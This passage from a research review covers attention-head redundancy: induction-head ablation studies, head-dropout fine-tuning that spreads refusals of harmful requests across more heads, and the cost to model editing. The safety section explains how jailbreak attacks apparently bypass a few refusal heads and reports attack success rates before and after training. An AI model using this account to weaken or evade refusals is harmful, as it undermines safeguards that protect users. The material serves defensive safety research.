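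The smaller loss may mean that the snippet-trained models had backup heads, or that they used induction less for these tasks. Removing more and more induction heads would help distinguish these explanations, since a redundant function should fail once its backups are gone too.

The 1B models trained with snippets tolerated the loss of their induction heads better but scored lower on the tasks, at 14.7 to 15.2% compared with 20.0% for the natural-text model. Without its induction heads, the natural-text model would still have scored about 16.1%, higher than any snippet model with all its heads. A model can therefore lose a larger share of its performance and still be the better one to use.

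Sabry and Belz caution that the loss of natural text may explain part of this gap. The 1B models trained with snippets had a perplexity of 14.9 on new natural text, compared with 14.1 for the natural-text model. The difference was larger for smaller models, at about 4 points for the 0.13B models. On 14 standard benchmarks, however, all the 1B models scored between 23.6 and 24.3%, so the disadvantage appeared mainly on the simpler tasks.

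The reversed snippets, which serve as a partial control, hardly taught the models to copy backwards but still reduced the damage from removing induction heads. Some of the effect may therefore have come from artificial repetition of any kind, or from having less natural text, rather than from extra practice at forward copying. A control with snippets of random tokens that never repeat would help to distinguish these explanations.

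Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) pushed training in the opposite direction in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, and their experiment included a control of this kind. They trained a 1B model without counting its errors on tokens it could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower.

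Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated 93.7% of the random tokens correctly, this control 93.5%, and the model with less incentive to copy 13.3%. The drop in copying was therefore due to which tokens were excluded, not just to the smaller amount of training signal.

Tasks that required the model to produce an answer without copying were much less affected. The new model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The new model's function-vector heads still developed and mattered, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that larger models depend more on these heads than on induction heads for learning from examples.

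Şahin and colleagues reduced copying instead of spreading it across more heads, so their result does not test whether spreading a function improves robustness. It does show that developers can change how many heads specialise in copying by changing how much training rewards it. The main comparison used one training run per method, although two further runs with different random starting values showed similar trends.

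### Spreading refusals of harmful requests

The single-point-of-failure argument applies more directly to refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusals in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters depended on a limited share of the heads.

The heads most closely associated with refusal seem to be at different depths in different models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that they are mainly in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but at a wider range of depths in Gemma. It also notes that these heads do not form a complete circuit. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models suppress refusal. Whether a model refuses may therefore depend on the balance between heads that promote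 refusal and heads that suppress it, and training a model to spread the promoting function across more heads would change only one side of that balance.

Huang and colleagues argue that attacks succeed partly by bypassing the heads that support refusal. Their evidence is that these heads respond less strongly to attack prompts than to plain harmful requests. This is only a correlation, and a prompt that hides its purpose could weaken the response of many parts of the model at once. If the argument is right, a model that spreads refusal over more heads should be harder to attack.

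They tested this by fine-tuning the models with dropout on whole heads. The training data had two parts. The first contained 256 harmful requests with the responses that the original model gave, and the second contained ordinary instructions, also with the original model's responses. The objective combines them:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_1}(y\mid x)\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_2}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

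Here $D_H$ is the safety data, $D_B$ the benign data, and $\pi_{\theta,\beta}(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the recorded response $y$ to the request $x$ when each head drops out with probability $\beta$. The negative logarithm is small when this probability is high. Huang and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.5, so the model had to reproduce its safety responses with about half of its heads missing. They set $\beta_2$ to 0, so the model trained on the benign data with all its heads. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the benign data had four times the weight of the safety data, to protect the model's general abilities.

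With a head dropout rate of 0.5, if a refusal requires five particular heads, all five are present in only about 3% of the safety training steps. If any one of the five is enough, at least one is present in about 97% of the steps. The model can therefore lower its training loss by making several heads each able to support a refusal without the others.

The rescaling differs slightly from DropHead's. Huang and colleagues divide the remaining heads' outputs by the share of heads expected to remain, while DropHead divides them by the share that actually remains. At a dropout rate of 0.5, Huang and colleagues always double the outputs, whereas DropHead would multiply them by 1.33 if three of four heads happened to remain. Huang and colleagues also apply dropout equally in every layer, so their method does not require locating the important heads first.

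The next table compares the models before and after this training. The harmful-response columns give the range across four attacks designed to get around refusals. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model refuses.

| Model | Harmful responses: before | Harmful responses: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after | Over-refusal: before | Over-refusal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
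| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

Harmful-response rates fell from 38–100% to 0–21%. General ability changed little, and no score on the seven benchmarks fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Over-refusal rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other models, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing every suspicious request. These improvements are large, but an automated judge assessed the responses, and the tests used only existing attacks, so it is unclear how well the models would resist an attack designed for this kind of training.

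It is much less clear that spreading caused the improvement. Huang and colleagues report no control model fine-tuned on the same data without dropout. Their only related evidence is a footnote, with no figures, stating that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. Results at those rates don't show what would happen without dropout.

The models made ten passes through the training data, which included hundreds of safety responses, most of them presumably refusals. That extra training might have strengthened refusals even with every head present. Dropout also adds noise to training, which could make refusals more stable without distributing them across more heads. The gain can therefore be attributed only to the training procedure as a whole, and it is unclear how much of it came from spreading refusals across more heads.

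After the training, removing heads reduced refusals less, which is some evidence that the models had spread refusal across more heads. But as with DropHead, the models had been trained with heads missing, so they may have become more tolerant partly by adapting to that kind of damage. Additional refusal training without dropout might also have increased their tolerance.

A better experiment would compare fine-tuning without dropout, with ordinary dropout on individual values, and with dropout on whole heads, using the same data and number of updates. It would also measure how concentrated refusals were in a few heads of each model. If all three models resisted attacks equally well but only the last had spread its refusals, spreading would not explain the improvement. If resistance increased with spreading and the models were otherwise similar, the case for the weak-point view would be much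 stronger.

### The cost to editing and interpretability

Spreading a function across many heads could make it harder for attackers to disrupt, but also harder for developers to change deliberately. The model would therefore lose some of the advantages of keeping the function in a module.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) provides the best evidence that dropout makes models harder to edit. Liu and colleagues trained BERT models with and without ordinary dropout, then tried to replace learned facts using two editing methods. The first, MEND, trains a small network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. It succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. The second, ReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal vectors along a few directions. It worked about equally well with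 and without dropout.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not look for the copies directly. Their experiment also applied dropout to individual values instead of whole heads, and the facts they edited are probably stored mainly in MLP blocks. Their result makes it plausible that models trained with head dropout are harder to edit, but nobody has measured this for the models of Zhou and colleagues or Huang and colleagues.

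Even a few copies could make a function much harder to remove. Suppose an editor has an 80% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. The editor would remove a function with one copy 80% of the time, but a function with five copies only 33% of the time. The same calculation applies to an attacker who needs to disable all five.

Liu and colleagues also found that BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, performed better when trained without ordinary dropout. They had lower language-modelling loss and better results, some only slightly, on tests of grammar, question answering and inference. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training still gave worse results than using none.

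This seems to conflict with the gains from DropHead, but the training conditions were different. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers for ten passes over each dataset, which risks overfitting. Large language models usually get only one pass over their training text, so they have much less to gain from protection against overfitting, and their developers have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues did not use DropHead in pretraining, so whether dropping whole heads would help or hurt under those conditions is an open question.

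*The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so leaving out dropout does not guarantee that functions stay localised. The paper suggests that training might occasionally break components, which would favour models that can work without them. If so, some redundancy would develop even when developers do nothing to encourage it.

More redundancy would also make a model harder to interpret. Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as a challenge for researchers who use ablation to measure importance. Training that deliberately created more interchangeable heads, like B and C in the worked example, would make this problem worse.

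Extra heads may also add noise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a one-layer attention model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which redundant heads keep adding variance to the output unless the step that normalises attention suppresses them. The paper notes that redundant components become harmless in a different simplified model of in-context learning, so the harm depends on the design and the task.

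Developers may be able to spread some functions across many heads while leaving others concentrated. For example, they might want refusals to be hard to remove but private information or hazardous knowledge to be easy to remove. Huang and colleagues' two dropout rates are a step towards this, because only the safety data require the model to work with missing heads. But both parts of the objective update the same weights, so the training could spread other functions too. Their benchmark scores show that the model kept its general ability, but they don't show whether that ability stayed in the same heads. A simple check would be to compare how concentrated arithmetic is before and after the training.
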